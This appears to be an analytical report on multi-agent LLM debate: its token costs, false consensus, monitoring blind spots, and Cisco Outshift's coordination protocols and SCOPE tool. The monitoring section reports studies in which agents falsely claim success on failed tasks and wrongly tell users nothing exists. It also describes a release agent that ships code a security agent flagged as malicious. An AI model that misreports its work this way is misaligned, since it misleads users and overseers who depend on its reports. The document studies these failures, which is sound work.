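Early agreement therefore saves a lot only if it ends the debate. A team of five that agrees in round 2 and stops there saves 8,500 tokens. If the software runs three rounds regardless, the agents still read everything, and cutting their last answers from 300 tokens to 100 would save 1,000 tokens, or 5%.

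Bertalanič and Fortuna always ran three rounds, and their results only partly fit Pandey's account. On academic questions, Qwen and Llama agents wrote 17% to 18% less when they debated than when they rechecked their answers alone, but reading one another's answers nearly tripled the total token cost. Ministral agents wrote almost twice as much when they debated, although about 80% ended up with the answer most common among their peers.

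Conformity can also make a debate longer. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) found that agents that echo each other instead of engaging critically need extra rounds to reach consensus, which raises the cost. For example, two agents could defer to each other and swap answers. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a design for cheaper debates, includes a rule that ends the discussion when two agents keep swapping.

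### Cost per session and cost per correct result

Pandey argues that companies should pay for a team's results rather than judge it by cost per agent. One simple measure is the cost of a session divided by the share of sessions that end with the right answer. The token counts below come from the five-agent example, and the accuracies are invented.

| Team | Tokens per session | Share right | Tokens per correct result |
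|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions, agrees in round 2 | 11,000 | 25% | 44,000 |
| Hard questions, argues through round 3 | 19,500 | 60% | 32,500 |
| Easier questions, agrees in round 2 | 11,000 | 70% | 15,700 |
| Easier questions, argues through round 3 | 19,500 | 90% | 21,700 |

The team that agrees early uses fewer tokens per session. It still uses more tokens per correct result on the hard questions, as Pandey warns, but fewer on the easier ones. If it is right more than 56% of the time (11,000 / 19,500), it uses fewer tokens per correct result than the team that debates longer, even if that team is always right.

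This measure is also flawed, because it leaves out the damage that wrong answers do. *iMAD* (2025) compares methods by accuracy per token, and a single agent reasoning step by step scores best even though the debating teams are more accurate. On the easier questions in the table, the longer debate uses 8,500 extra tokens and avoids a wrong answer one time in five, so avoiding one error takes 42,500 extra tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that is about 21 cents. Few companies would refuse to pay that to avoid a mistake in a sales contract, if the longer debate does prevent mistakes.

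### What the extra tokens buy

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, the extra tokens mostly didn't prevent mistakes. The table shows token use for Qwen2.5-7B, with tokens per right answer calculated from each method's accuracy.

| Method | Mathematics: tokens per question | Mathematics: tokens per right answer | Academic subjects: tokens per question | Academic subjects: tokens per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
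| One agent, short attempt | 207 | 810 | 253 | 440 |
| One agent, longer attempt | 630 | 1,450 | 619 | 930 |
| Ten agents rechecking alone, then a vote | 5,396 | 8,850 | 6,170 | 9,250 |
| Ten agents debating, then a vote | 18,240 | 31,000 | 17,401 | 28,700 |

In mathematics, a short attempt by one agent is the cheapest way to get a right answer, but it is wrong about three-quarters of the time. Having one agent recheck its own work costs more but is far more accurate, so it makes sense when errors are expensive. Debate costs about three times as much as rechecking and is slightly less accurate, so rechecking is the better choice however expensive errors are.

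On the academic questions, one Qwen agent allowed a longer attempt matched the accuracy of the ten that each rechecked their answers alone, at a tenth of the cost. The longer attempt used a different prompt, which may account for some of the improvement. The longer attempt also made Ministral worse at mathematics.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also varied how many of the other nine agents each Qwen agent could read. These are the results on the academic questions:

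| Other agents read | Tokens per question | Agents sharing the most common answer | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,854 | 81.6% | 60.7% |
| 4 | 10,316 | 85.4% | 59.7% |
| 9 | 17,401 | 90.1% | 60.7% |

Having each agent read responses from more teammates more than doubled the token cost and made the agents agree more, but the teams were right no more often. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, no team changed its answer to any question between rounds 2 and 3, so the third round used tokens for no benefit.

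Debate did help Qwen3-8B, whose team got five more of the 100 academic questions right than a single agent. The team used 21,472 tokens per question and the single agent 1,473, so each additional right answer took about 400,000 more tokens. Those tokens would cost $2 at the price used above, which is still cheap for an important decision.

In the Virginia Tech collection, debates that ended after one round were right far more often than longer ones, probably because the questions were easier. A company that treated its cheapest sessions as the most suspect would have focused on the debates that were more often right. In *From Debate to Decision*, teams were unanimous and wrong on about 17% of the engineering questions, whether they stopped at the first unanimous answer or debated for three full rounds.

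### One agent against a team on the same budget

A team usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) did this for thinking tokens, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The study tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. A single agent could use the whole budget, while teams had to divide it among their members. In the debating team, two agents answered separately and criticised each other, and a third step chose the final answer.

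| Thinking-token budget | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate was the most consistently strong of the five team designs, but on average it beat the single agent only with a budget of 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. Beyond 1,000 tokens, increasing the budget tenfold added less than one percentage point to the single agent's accuracy.

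Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. A message that an agent writes from a document can't contain more information about the answer than the document does, and it may contain less. They assume that the single agent makes full use of what it reads. When they replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team that worked through the question in steps did clearly better than one agent.

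Their budget leaves out the cost of reading, and this omission favours teams. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) includes that cost. Across 23 small models, debating agents generated about as much text as agents that answered nine times separately and voted. But rereading made the total token cost of debate 2.3 to 4.1 times as high, and debate was no more accurate.

A fixed budget also limits how large a useful team can be. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that each extra agent can improve a vote but leaves less of the budget for the others' reasoning. In one of its calculations, the best team size is 4.9 agents.

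Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 team set-ups from nine studies to see how much such comparisons matter. In 123 of the set-ups, the team had beaten a single answer from one agent. In 53 of those 123, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several separate attempts. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so this isn't a fair sample of all research.

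Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment comes closest to testing whether false consensus is associated with low token costs. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated academic questions for three rounds, using 19,571 tokens per question, and ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions. Five copies answering separately, at less than a quarter of the cost, were unanimous and wrong on 2.4%. Part of the gap arises because agents that never talk are less often unanimous about anything. Even so, debate cost more and produced far more of the failures that Pandey associates with cheap procedures.

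Using more tokens also didn't make up for missing information. In another of these experiments, five agents each saw only part of the evidence for a choice among four candidates. They used 23,604 tokens debating and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than random guessing. One agent with all the evidence used 777 tokens and chose correctly 92.5% of the time.

### Why monitoring misses a wrong answer

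Ordinary monitoring checks whether software is running, and software can keep running while giving wrong answers. When one program sends a request to another over the web, the reply includes a status code. The code 200 means that the server handled the request successfully, whether or not the text in the reply is true.

Steinder and Franke (2026) write in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that the health checks companies use for cloud software show whether a program has crashed or stopped responding, but not whether its replies are correct. An agent's mistake may also surface long after it happened, for example when an outdated record it read at step 3 causes a failure at step 18.

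*FailureAtlas* (2026) gives an example in which software between the user and the model loses one of the user's messages. The model replies without it and makes something up. The reply arrives on time and in the right format, so the monitoring system counts it as a success.

Newer tools made for language models record much more, including prompts, replies, token use and calls to other software. In *ADE-PRF*, Liu (2026) argues that someone still has to read these records to tell whether an agent's work is reliable. Liu is promoting a new monitoring framework, but the point about existing tools agrees with Steinder and Franke's. Pandey's claim about dashboards applies to what they usually measure, since a company that stores its agents' answers can also grade them and put the results on a dashboard.

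Agents themselves often miss the problem. In Li and Guo's *SilentProbe* (2026), 12 models used online services that returned the success code 200 even for requests they couldn't interpret. A service might return an empty list because it didn't recognise the agent's word for a category. The models detected the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they wrongly reported to the user that there was nothing to find. Listing the accepted words in the service's machine-readable description cut failures from 88 out of 88 attempts to none out of 89.

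Asking an agent whether it succeeded isn't a reliable check either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed tasks whose records showed what had really happened. In customer service tasks, the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failures when only it could act, and in 3% when the user could also act. Other language models were poor at spotting these false claims because they tended to accept confident closing remarks. They scored at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while simple word-counting software scored 0.83 on the same tasks.

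More tests don't necessarily help. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in daily use with 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, all of which passed during most of its 22 unnoticed failures. The researchers had selected failures that the tests missed, so this doesn't show how often the tests worked. The most productive way to detect failures was to have a person look at the output as a user would. In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), an automated observer built to do the same job had ten unnoticed failures of its own, including two confident false accusations.

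Checking the content can work when the checker knows what a right answer looks like. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) fed agents plausible but wrong information. Without a content check, 13.2% to 17.6% of runs ended in an unnoticed failure, compared with none when a check was used. According to the paper, this result may not hold for other kinds of error.

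A company doesn't need to check every session to discover a problem as large as the one Outshift found. If teams are wrong 75% of the time, the chance that five randomly chosen sessions are all right is about one in a thousand. But at an error rate of 5%, someone would have to check 59 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong result, and would need to know the right answer to each.

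## Whether coordination matters more than shared context

Pandey is right that shared context doesn't guarantee good teamwork among agents, but experiments so far don't show that coordination matters more. The coordination procedures that helped most worked by passing facts from agents that had them to agents that didn't. Pandey's main example, a sales deal, also illustrates a different problem from the one the 75% figure measures.

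### Pandey's argument

At the VentureBeat event, Marshall asked whether shared memory could solve the problem, and mentioned PayPal and other companies that are building memory systems for their agents. Pandey's answer, as VentureBeat reports it, has four steps:

1. Each agent pursues the goal of its role. In a sales deal, the sales agent wants revenue quickly, the finance agent protects the margin and the legal agent checks contractual obligations.
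2. Common memory gives the agents the same knowledge but doesn't change those goals.
3. The deal can therefore stall even if every agent is well informed.
4. Companies need ways for agents to agree on intent before they start, negotiate while they work and verify the joint result afterwards.

An invented example shows how the first three steps can hold. Suppose a company wants the most profitable of three contracts:

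| Contract | Revenue | Margin | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large discount | $1,000,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Small discount | $800,000 | 25% | $200,000 |
| Full price | $400,000 | 40% | $160,000 |

An agent that maximises revenue picks the large discount, and one that maximises margin picks the full price. Neither picks the small discount, which earns the company the most. Both can already read the whole table, so more information would not change their choices.

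But the fourth step doesn't follow. The company could tell both agents to maximise profit, and they would pick the small discount without negotiating. An agent receives its goal as text, just as it receives its background knowledge, so a company could write the goal into the standard operating procedures that Pandey counts as context.

Shared context works less well when the goal is hard to write down. No document can anticipate every conflict between, say, a delivery date and a legal risk. Companies also can't always share everything. "You can't give the finance agent the same access engineering has," Pandey said, and a single deal might involve agents from Salesforce, Microsoft and Workday. Negotiation has a clearer purpose in these cases.

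Pandey said that companies need shared memory but can't solve coordination "through context alone". Outshift had also treated context and coordination as parts of one remedy in earlier statements. VentureBeat's *AI agents can talk to each other*, an earlier article about the Internet of Cognition, describes the problem as agents that share neither intent nor context. Pandey's *Scaling Out Superintelligence* (2026) calls for infrastructure that would enable "shared intent and shared context".

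### What the 100,000-user example shows

In Pandey's example of the misunderstood requirement, the customer needs a system for 100,000 users at the same time and gives that number to the sales agent, which passes it on. The engineering agents then build for 100,000 users in total. If 5% of users are typically online at once, the system would handle 5,000 people at a time, a twentieth of what the customer needs.

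Pandey calls this a failure of goal alignment that happens before any agent starts work. But the sales and engineering agents share the goal of giving the customer the right feature, and they are missing one fact. If the sales agent's notes had included "at the same time", the engineering agents could have read them and built the right system without negotiating.

Shared memory would help only if somebody had recorded what the customer meant. If the customer just said "100,000 users", every agent would read the same ambiguous note. The agents could discuss it before starting, agree that it meant total users, and still be wrong. One of them has to notice the ambiguity and ask the customer. Asking is a form of coordination, but it works by supplying missing context.

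*Global Coherence* (2026) tested how well agents do without the fact that determines the answer. In each of 40 tasks, an agent read a log of 60 changes that three teams had made to a shared setting and had to name the current version, which depended on the last change. When the agent could see that change, every method got all 40 tasks right. When the researchers hid it, three answers fitted the log equally well, so guessing would get about 13 right. Pairing a planner with a verifier got 13, a vote among five attempts got 13 out of 39, and varying the reasoning effort got between 12 and 17.

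If k answers are equally likely given everything the agents can see, they can't find the right one more than 1/k of the time, however long they discuss it. If "100,000 users" has two equally likely readings, for example, they will be right at most half the time.

Instructions do get distorted as agents pass them on, so the example describes a real weakness. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* found that agents often dropped or altered limits, such as price ceilings and approval requirements, when they delegated work. In the Virginia Tech debates, where each agent read the question directly, Pitre and colleagues found agents working from different interpretations in only 98 of 3,211 failed debates (3%).

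### Rival goals and easy agreement

Pandey's argument combines two problems. The agents in the sales deal want different things and may fail to agree, while the agents in the debates behind the 75% figure all agreed on the wrong outcome.

The remedies can conflict. A procedure that helps rivals resolve their differences could make an agreeable team reach consensus even sooner, when that team needs to leave its disagreements unresolved until someone has checked the answer.

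Outshift's debates could have had both poor coordination and a lack of shared context. If the five agents had conflicting goals, they may have compromised on terms that were bad for the company, and better negotiation might have helped. VentureBeat's account doesn't include the positions the agents gave up.

Agents with opposing interests can also agree too easily. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, buyers' and sellers' agents negotiated contracts while holding private information about prices and performance. In 73 of 175 valid agreements (42%), different terms would have made at least one side better off without hurting the other. Teams of four did worse than teams of two. These agents represented different companies, so they had more reason to withhold information than five agents working for the same company.

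A direct test of Pandey's case would compare teams with and without a negotiation procedure, using agents in one company that have full information but different role goals. In the closest independent experiments, every agent has the same goal.

### Documents and team structure

Pitre and colleagues' comparisons suggest that information can matter far more than organisation for teams with a common goal. They compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. On the two sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, access to supporting documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 33 to 44 percentage points). Increasing the team from three to seven agents, adding a supervisor or assigning explicit roles did not significantly reduce failures.

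Team structure changed how teams failed. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overrode a correct minority. Teams with a supervisor switched back and forth between answers less often. Premature consensus was about equally common regardless of team size, roles or supervision, but it was rarer when agents had documents.

The accuracy of the five-agent teams shows how easily a benefit of information can look like a benefit of organisation:

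| Team | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34% | 16% |
| Assigned roles, with documents for some agents | 75% | 44% |
| Documents or search tools, no assigned roles | 77% | 50% |

Accuracy more than doubled in teams with assigned roles, but access to documents may explain the gain. Those teams included an agent that could read supporting documents, and teams with documents but no roles did slightly better. On financial questions, five-agent teams with a calculator were 44% accurate with roles and 48% accurate without them.

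These results count against Pandey's claim if it means simply that poor teamwork is the main problem and missing information is secondary. They are less relevant to his actual argument, which concerns companies that already give their agents good information, because the teams without documents had to rely on what their models already knew. Pitre and colleagues also did not test procedures for agreeing on intent, negotiating or verifying a joint result, which are different from assigning a supervisor or roles. Nor did they study software teams or agents that work through shared files.

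The results support a modest version of Pandey's point. Having documents prevented many failures, including some cases of premature consensus. But teams with documents still failed more than a third of the time, and a larger share of their failures involved flawed agreement.

### Coordination with the information held constant

If a better-organised team also has more information, either advantage could explain its better results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* addresses this by testing five designs with the same information. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and no web search. They forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all settled after the model's training data ended.

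The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

| Design | Average Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
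| Three separate forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| A planner directing specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Revision until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The design that pushed agents to agree performed worst. Its three agents revised their forecasts for up to three rounds, stopping once they were within five percentage points of one another. Averaging separate forecasts did nearly as well as the best design at less than a third of the cost. No design beat the market's prices, which scored 0.152.

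The gaps are small, and no two designs differed significantly once the researchers corrected for ten comparisons. They estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm that forced agreement is worse than the other designs, if the gaps stayed the same size. The experiment therefore gives only tentative evidence that coordination methods matter when all the agents have the same information and goal, and it doesn't support the idea that more coordination is always better.

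Theory also predicts limited gains here, because agents can give one another new information only when they have different evidence.

### Facts that only one agent holds

The best evidence for coordination comes from teams whose members hold different facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 tasks of this kind. In one, four agents must choose between three destinations in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels ready, East Town has shelter, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

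- The river is almost level with the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because it still has a driveway, but no agent can work that out from its own information.

Across all 65 tasks, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had every fact. The agents didn't know that their teammates had different information, and they often agreed on an option before sharing their private facts. Longer discussion didn't solve the problem, and on three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 teams' accuracy fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20.

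Li and colleagues then tried several procedures on 18 tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with an agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange of facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the exchange, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the leading option may be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and any remaining doubts before voting. Nobody tells the agents which facts are missing.

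This result strongly supports Pandey's view that coordination can matter, because the teams had the same facts as before and only the way they talked changed. But the exchange works partly by spreading those facts, and revealing everything at the start worked even better. Giving every agent all the facts is the simpler remedy when a company can do it. The exchange is more useful when there is too much material to share, or when agents are allowed to pass on particular facts but not their full records.

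Telling an agent to disagree is a less reliable remedy. In a smaller test by Li and colleagues, making one of four agents a dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Easy agreement can also keep useful facts from changing anyone's mind. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with split evidence, where debating teams did worse than random guessing, all five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of tasks. When all five had chosen the wrong candidate, an agent abandoned that choice 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when it saw messages about other tasks instead of its teammates' messages. These agents ran on the small Llama 3.1 8B model, so stronger agents may resist their teammates' influence better.

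How a team divides its reading also matters. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) tested whether agents could find contradictions between documents when a lead agent had to delegate the work. Delegation helped only when one worker read both conflicting claims. In those cases, the team found 34.2% of the contradictions, compared with 22.5% for a single agent. When different workers read the two claims, the team found 10.0% and a single agent found 18.9% on the same cases.

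### Checks that can stop a mistake

The case for Pandey's third mechanism, verifying the joint result, is stronger, because agents rarely check one another unprompted. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* covers more than 2,500 sessions with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The researchers found that agents checked one another's factual claims against a source only when the procedure required it. In one legal task, the lead agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, although another agent, which it had never contacted, had the document.

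A check is of little use if no agent has to act on it. In one software release from the same sessions, a security agent flagged a malicious package and said to block it, but the agent in charge of the release shipped the code anyway.

Xie and colleagues measured how much the ability to stop errors matters. Their message filter splits each message into individual claims, checks doubtful ones against a knowledge base, and blocks or withdraws those that fail. On average across three agent frameworks, it kept a planted error out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strict it was. When agents reviewed their own messages instead, they kept the error out in 32% of runs. In a separate test, a version of the filter that couldn't block or withdraw claims kept the error out in only 3.1% of runs, barely more than the 2.2% with no filter.

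The filter used 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens per usable result as self-review. It also depends on context, because it can detect a false claim only if its knowledge base contains the relevant facts.

A warning before agents settle on an answer might be cheaper than checking every claim. Pitre and colleagues trained a model to predict three kinds of error one round before they began. It used the agents' answers and stated confidence but ignored their arguments. The researchers tested it on the 304 paired debates and compared it with never giving a warning:

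| Error | Correct predictions without warnings | Correct predictions with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 56% | 66% |
| Disagreement that the team fails to resolve | 55% | 58% |
| Failure to recover after an agent gives no answer | 69% | 89% |

These percentages measure how often the model correctly predicted an error or its absence, not how often the teams answered correctly. The model gave advance warning of premature consensus in 69% of the debates where it occurred, and 60% of its premature consensus warnings were correct. Pitre and colleagues did not test whether acting on the warnings would improve the teams' answers.

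Premature consensus was about as common in debates that reached the right answer as in those that reached a wrong one, so even perfect warnings of it would not identify the teams with wrong answers. A company could use the warnings to decide which debates to check, but it would still need a separate way to find the right answer.

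## Outshift's protocols and monitoring tools

Outshift built four tools to give agent teams the coordination Pandey says they lack. ACCORD and CONCORD are protocols, or rules for exchanging messages, that help agents agree on a task and negotiate while they work on it. SCOPE looks for failures in traces, and MAS-Lab tests whether a team produces the result its owners wanted. Outshift doesn't appear to have published any test of whether these tools reduce false consensus. The closest evidence is an experiment on ambiguous requests, where a related protocol did somewhat better than letting agents ask questions in their own words.

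### What existing standards do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data. A booking agent could use it to search a flight database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed and the Linux Foundation now hosts, connects agents to each other. A planning agent could use it to send the booking agent a task and get the result back.

AGNTCY, Outshift's earlier project, adds discovery, identity and messaging services around these exchanges. It also includes a monitoring tool, according to LeMagIT's *Réseaux d'IA : Cisco lance la V1 d'Agntcy, l'Internet des agents* (2026). Outshift's Guillaume De Saint Marc said in February 2026 that the project had nearly 100 partners, up from about 15 a year earlier. Most are start-ups, but Google, Red Hat, Dell and Oracle are also partners. He presented AGNTCY as a complement to MCP and A2A, and his team maintains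 A2A's Python software kit.

Pandey objects that these standards ignore what messages mean. An earlier VentureBeat article illustrates this with a patient who needs a specialist. The symptom agent has the patient's history but doesn't pass it on, so the pharmacy agent might recommend a drug that conflicts with it. Every message is valid, and every agent completes its own task. As in the 100,000-user example, though, the problem is a missing fact, and a rule requiring the symptom agent to always send the history would also solve it.

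### A layer for meaning

Charles Fleming, Pandey and two colleagues at Cisco proposed a more general solution in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. Network engineers traditionally describe a network as seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications at the top, with each layer relying on the one below. Fleming and colleagues treat HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, as the seventh layer and add two more.

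Their communication layer standardises how agents talk. Each message names its sender and receiver and is labelled with its purpose, such as REQUEST, PROPOSE or REFUSE. MCP and A2A already do much of this. The semantic layer, which sits above the communication layer, deals with what the content means. Before starting a task, the agents agree on a schema, a machine-readable list of the terms and details the task requires. The paper's name for this is a "Shared Context", but it is much narrower than the shared memory and documents in Pandey's argument.

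Suppose a planning agent needs a flight "to New York for next Tuesday from LAX", the code for Los Angeles airport. The request would go through these steps:

1. The planning agent lists the schemas it supports. The booking agent chooses a travel schema that both know, and the planning agent confirms the choice. They can reuse it for later requests.
2. The schema requires an origin, a destination and a date. The planning agent's software enters LAX as the origin and turns "next Tuesday" into 4 November 2025.
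3. "New York" could mean any of several airports, so the software sends a formal query about the destination instead of guessing.
4. The answer completes the request, and the booking agent can look for a flight.

Step 2 shows the limits of this approach. Fleming and colleagues elsewhere give "next Tuesday" as an example of a phrase an agent might misread, but here the software picks a date without asking. A schema that requires a valid date would still accept the wrong Tuesday. A schema would also catch the 100,000-user mistake only if its designer had included separate fields for total and simultaneous users.

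Fleming and colleagues write that no current protocol lets agents find, negotiate and fix shared meanings. Some existing protocols do part of this. IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* describes the Agent Network Protocol, which has a layer for negotiating how to communicate. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes AITP, in which agents negotiate which interaction schemas they both support, which is close to step 1.

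### The experiment on ambiguous requests

Fleming and colleagues first published their design in November 2025, and a later version of the paper includes an experiment with models from 2026. They tested agents on general knowledge questions and flight requests, some of them ambiguous, and compared three methods. An agent could guess, decide whether to ask a question in ordinary language, or follow the protocol, which made it check each required detail and ask about any that was unclear. The table shows accuracy on the ambiguous requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Gemma, a weaker model from Google.

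| Requests and model | Guessing | Asking freely | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flights, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flights, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

The paper's summary emphasises a gain of 13 to 72 percentage points over guessing, but the gain over asking freely was 5 to 13 points. The second comparison is more useful, because a company can tell its agents to ask questions without adopting a new protocol. There were only 57 ambiguous flight requests, so Claude Sonnet's 5-point gain over asking freely amounts to three requests.

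The protocol used one model call per flight request, compared with about three when agents asked freely. On the ambiguous general questions, it used more calls (2, compared with 1.1 to 1.3). Agents that could choose whether to ask seldom did, which probably explains part of the protocol's advantage in accuracy.

The researchers removed the schema's list of possible meanings and ran Claude Sonnet again to test whether the schema mattered. In a sample of the general questions, accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell from 51% to 35%, barely above guessing, but on the flight requests it stayed at 72%. An agent doesn't need a list of airlines to notice that nobody has named one, but it may not realise that a question has two meanings unless it has seen both.

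Both methods that involve asking a person would probably do worse with real customers than in these tests, because the simulated person always knew the right answer, while a real customer might be vague or mistaken. The researchers also ran each test only once.

More importantly for the 75% figure, the experiment didn't include a debate. The semantic layer is also supposed to help large groups of agents reach consensus, for example by having them vote on a change and adopt it once enough of them accept it. Fleming and colleagues did not test this part. Consensus would keep agents from acting on different versions of the facts, but it wouldn't make the agreed version right. In the tank example, the agents would have adopted the wrong answer immediately under a simple majority rule.

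### ACCORD and CONCORD

ACCORD gets agents that interpret a task differently to agree on its intent before they begin. CONCORD helps them coordinate and negotiate if they diverge later. According to VentureBeat, both work on top of MCP and A2A, so a company wouldn't have to replace its existing connections. VentureBeat doesn't describe the messages the agents exchange or what happens if they can't agree. ACCORD has much the same purpose as the semantic layer and may use a similar procedure.

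The package on PyPI gives a better idea of how negotiation could work, although its description doesn't name ACCORD or CONCORD. Its negotiation agent uses NegMAS, a software library for automated negotiation, and the Semantic State Transfer Protocol from Pandey's January 2026 white paper. This protocol expresses what agents want to agree on in labels or formal logic, so that agents from different vendors can use it and people can check it.

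The package includes a simulated negotiation between two agents, and developers can set each agent's acceptance threshold, such as 0.4 for one and 0.3 for the other. Suppose the agents in the earlier sales example accept any of the three contracts that scores above their threshold. The margin agent scores each contract's margin as a share of the highest margin available, and the revenue agent does the same with revenue.

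| Contract | Margin agent's score | Revenue agent's score | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large discount | 0.25 | 1.00 | $100,000 |
| Small discount | 0.63 | 0.80 | $200,000 |
| Full price | 1.00 | 0.40 | $160,000 |

If the margin agent's threshold is 0.4 and the revenue agent's is 0.3, the margin agent rejects the large discount. Both agents would accept either of the other contracts, so the negotiation avoids the worst deal but could still settle on full price and cost the company $40,000. If both thresholds were 0.5, only the small discount would pass, and at 0.7 there would be no deal. Negotiation can help agents with rival goals, but the result depends on how well the agents' preferences and thresholds are set.

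It is less clear how either protocol would have helped in Outshift's debates. ACCORD might have exposed at the start whether the five agents had different goals or understood the question differently. But all five agents in the tank example understand that they need to find the filling time, and they could agree on that intent and still overlook the leak.

### How SCOPE reads traces

SCOPE (System for Cognitive Observability, Provenance and Explainability) reads traces in the OpenTelemetry format. Outshift by Cisco describes OpenTelemetry as an open-source, vendor-neutral framework for collecting performance figures, traces and logs. Many companies already use OpenTelemetry, so they may not need to record their agents' sessions separately. SCOPE checks what the agents said and did for drift from their shared goal, which requires traces that include the content of the agents' messages.

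VentureBeat doesn't explain how SCOPE determines that a team has drifted. AGNTCY's older monitoring tool, which Cisco has built into Splunk, gives some indication. According to LeMagIT, most of its measurements are simple counts, such as failed tool calls and exchanges between agents, but it also uses language models to rate the quality of the agents' work. In one test, it found the source of a fault in 15 minutes after engineers had spent four days on it. That is fast, but one fault isn't enough to show how often the tool's judgements are right.

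Outshift appears not to have published an error rate for SCOPE either. Even a fairly accurate detector can raise many false alarms if it looks for many kinds of failure. Suppose it checks for 14 kinds, the number on the Berkeley list, and has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting each one. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a flawless session is

1 − 0.95^14 = 51%

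Outshift may have used SCOPE to find the failures in its ChatDev sessions. If so, both the number of failures per session and the finding that every session had at least one depend partly on how often SCOPE is wrong.

SCOPE could also miss false consensus if it checks only for drift. A team can pursue the right goal throughout and still get the wrong answer, as the tank team does. SCOPE might still detect that nobody checked the calculation, but in Pitre and colleagues' paired debates, unchecked calculations were about as common in teams with the right answer as in teams with the wrong one.

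Other researchers are working on the same problem. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several tools for tracing agents' failures, including Watson, which its developers also describe as "cognitive observability". *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) combines detailed traces with planted faults, so that researchers can compare a faulty team with an unaltered one. Outshift could test SCOPE this way by recording how many planted failures it finds and how many failures it reports in sessions where none were planted. As a further check, people who don't know the outcomes could label a sample of the same traces.

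### The trip-planning test

Outshift's published example of SCOPE is a team of agents that plans trips. According to Newsroom America, standard monitoring scored the application's operational health at 66%, while SCOPE found four cognitive failures and scored its completion at 0%.

The example supports Pandey's point that software can run reasonably well without finishing the job. It is a less convincing demonstration of SCOPE. Pandey said dashboards would "show green" while outcomes got worse, but a score of 66% should already have prompted an investigation. The two scores also measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much SCOPE adds. If the team never produced a usable itinerary, a traveller could have noticed that without the trace.

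The summary doesn't give the number of trips, so 0% could mean a single failed trip. It also doesn't include a successful trip, so the example can't show that SCOPE can tell success from failure. The four failures may be the most useful part of SCOPE's result because they could help a developer find the cause, but the summary doesn't describe them or indicate whether anyone confirmed them.

### What MAS-Lab could test

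MAS-Lab is the best documented of the four tools because Cisco's engineers published trip-planning experiments with it in June. Developers describe a team of agents in a specification, which they keep separate from the software that runs the agents. They can then change one part of the team, send it the same requests and compare the results, though someone still has to define what counts as a good result.

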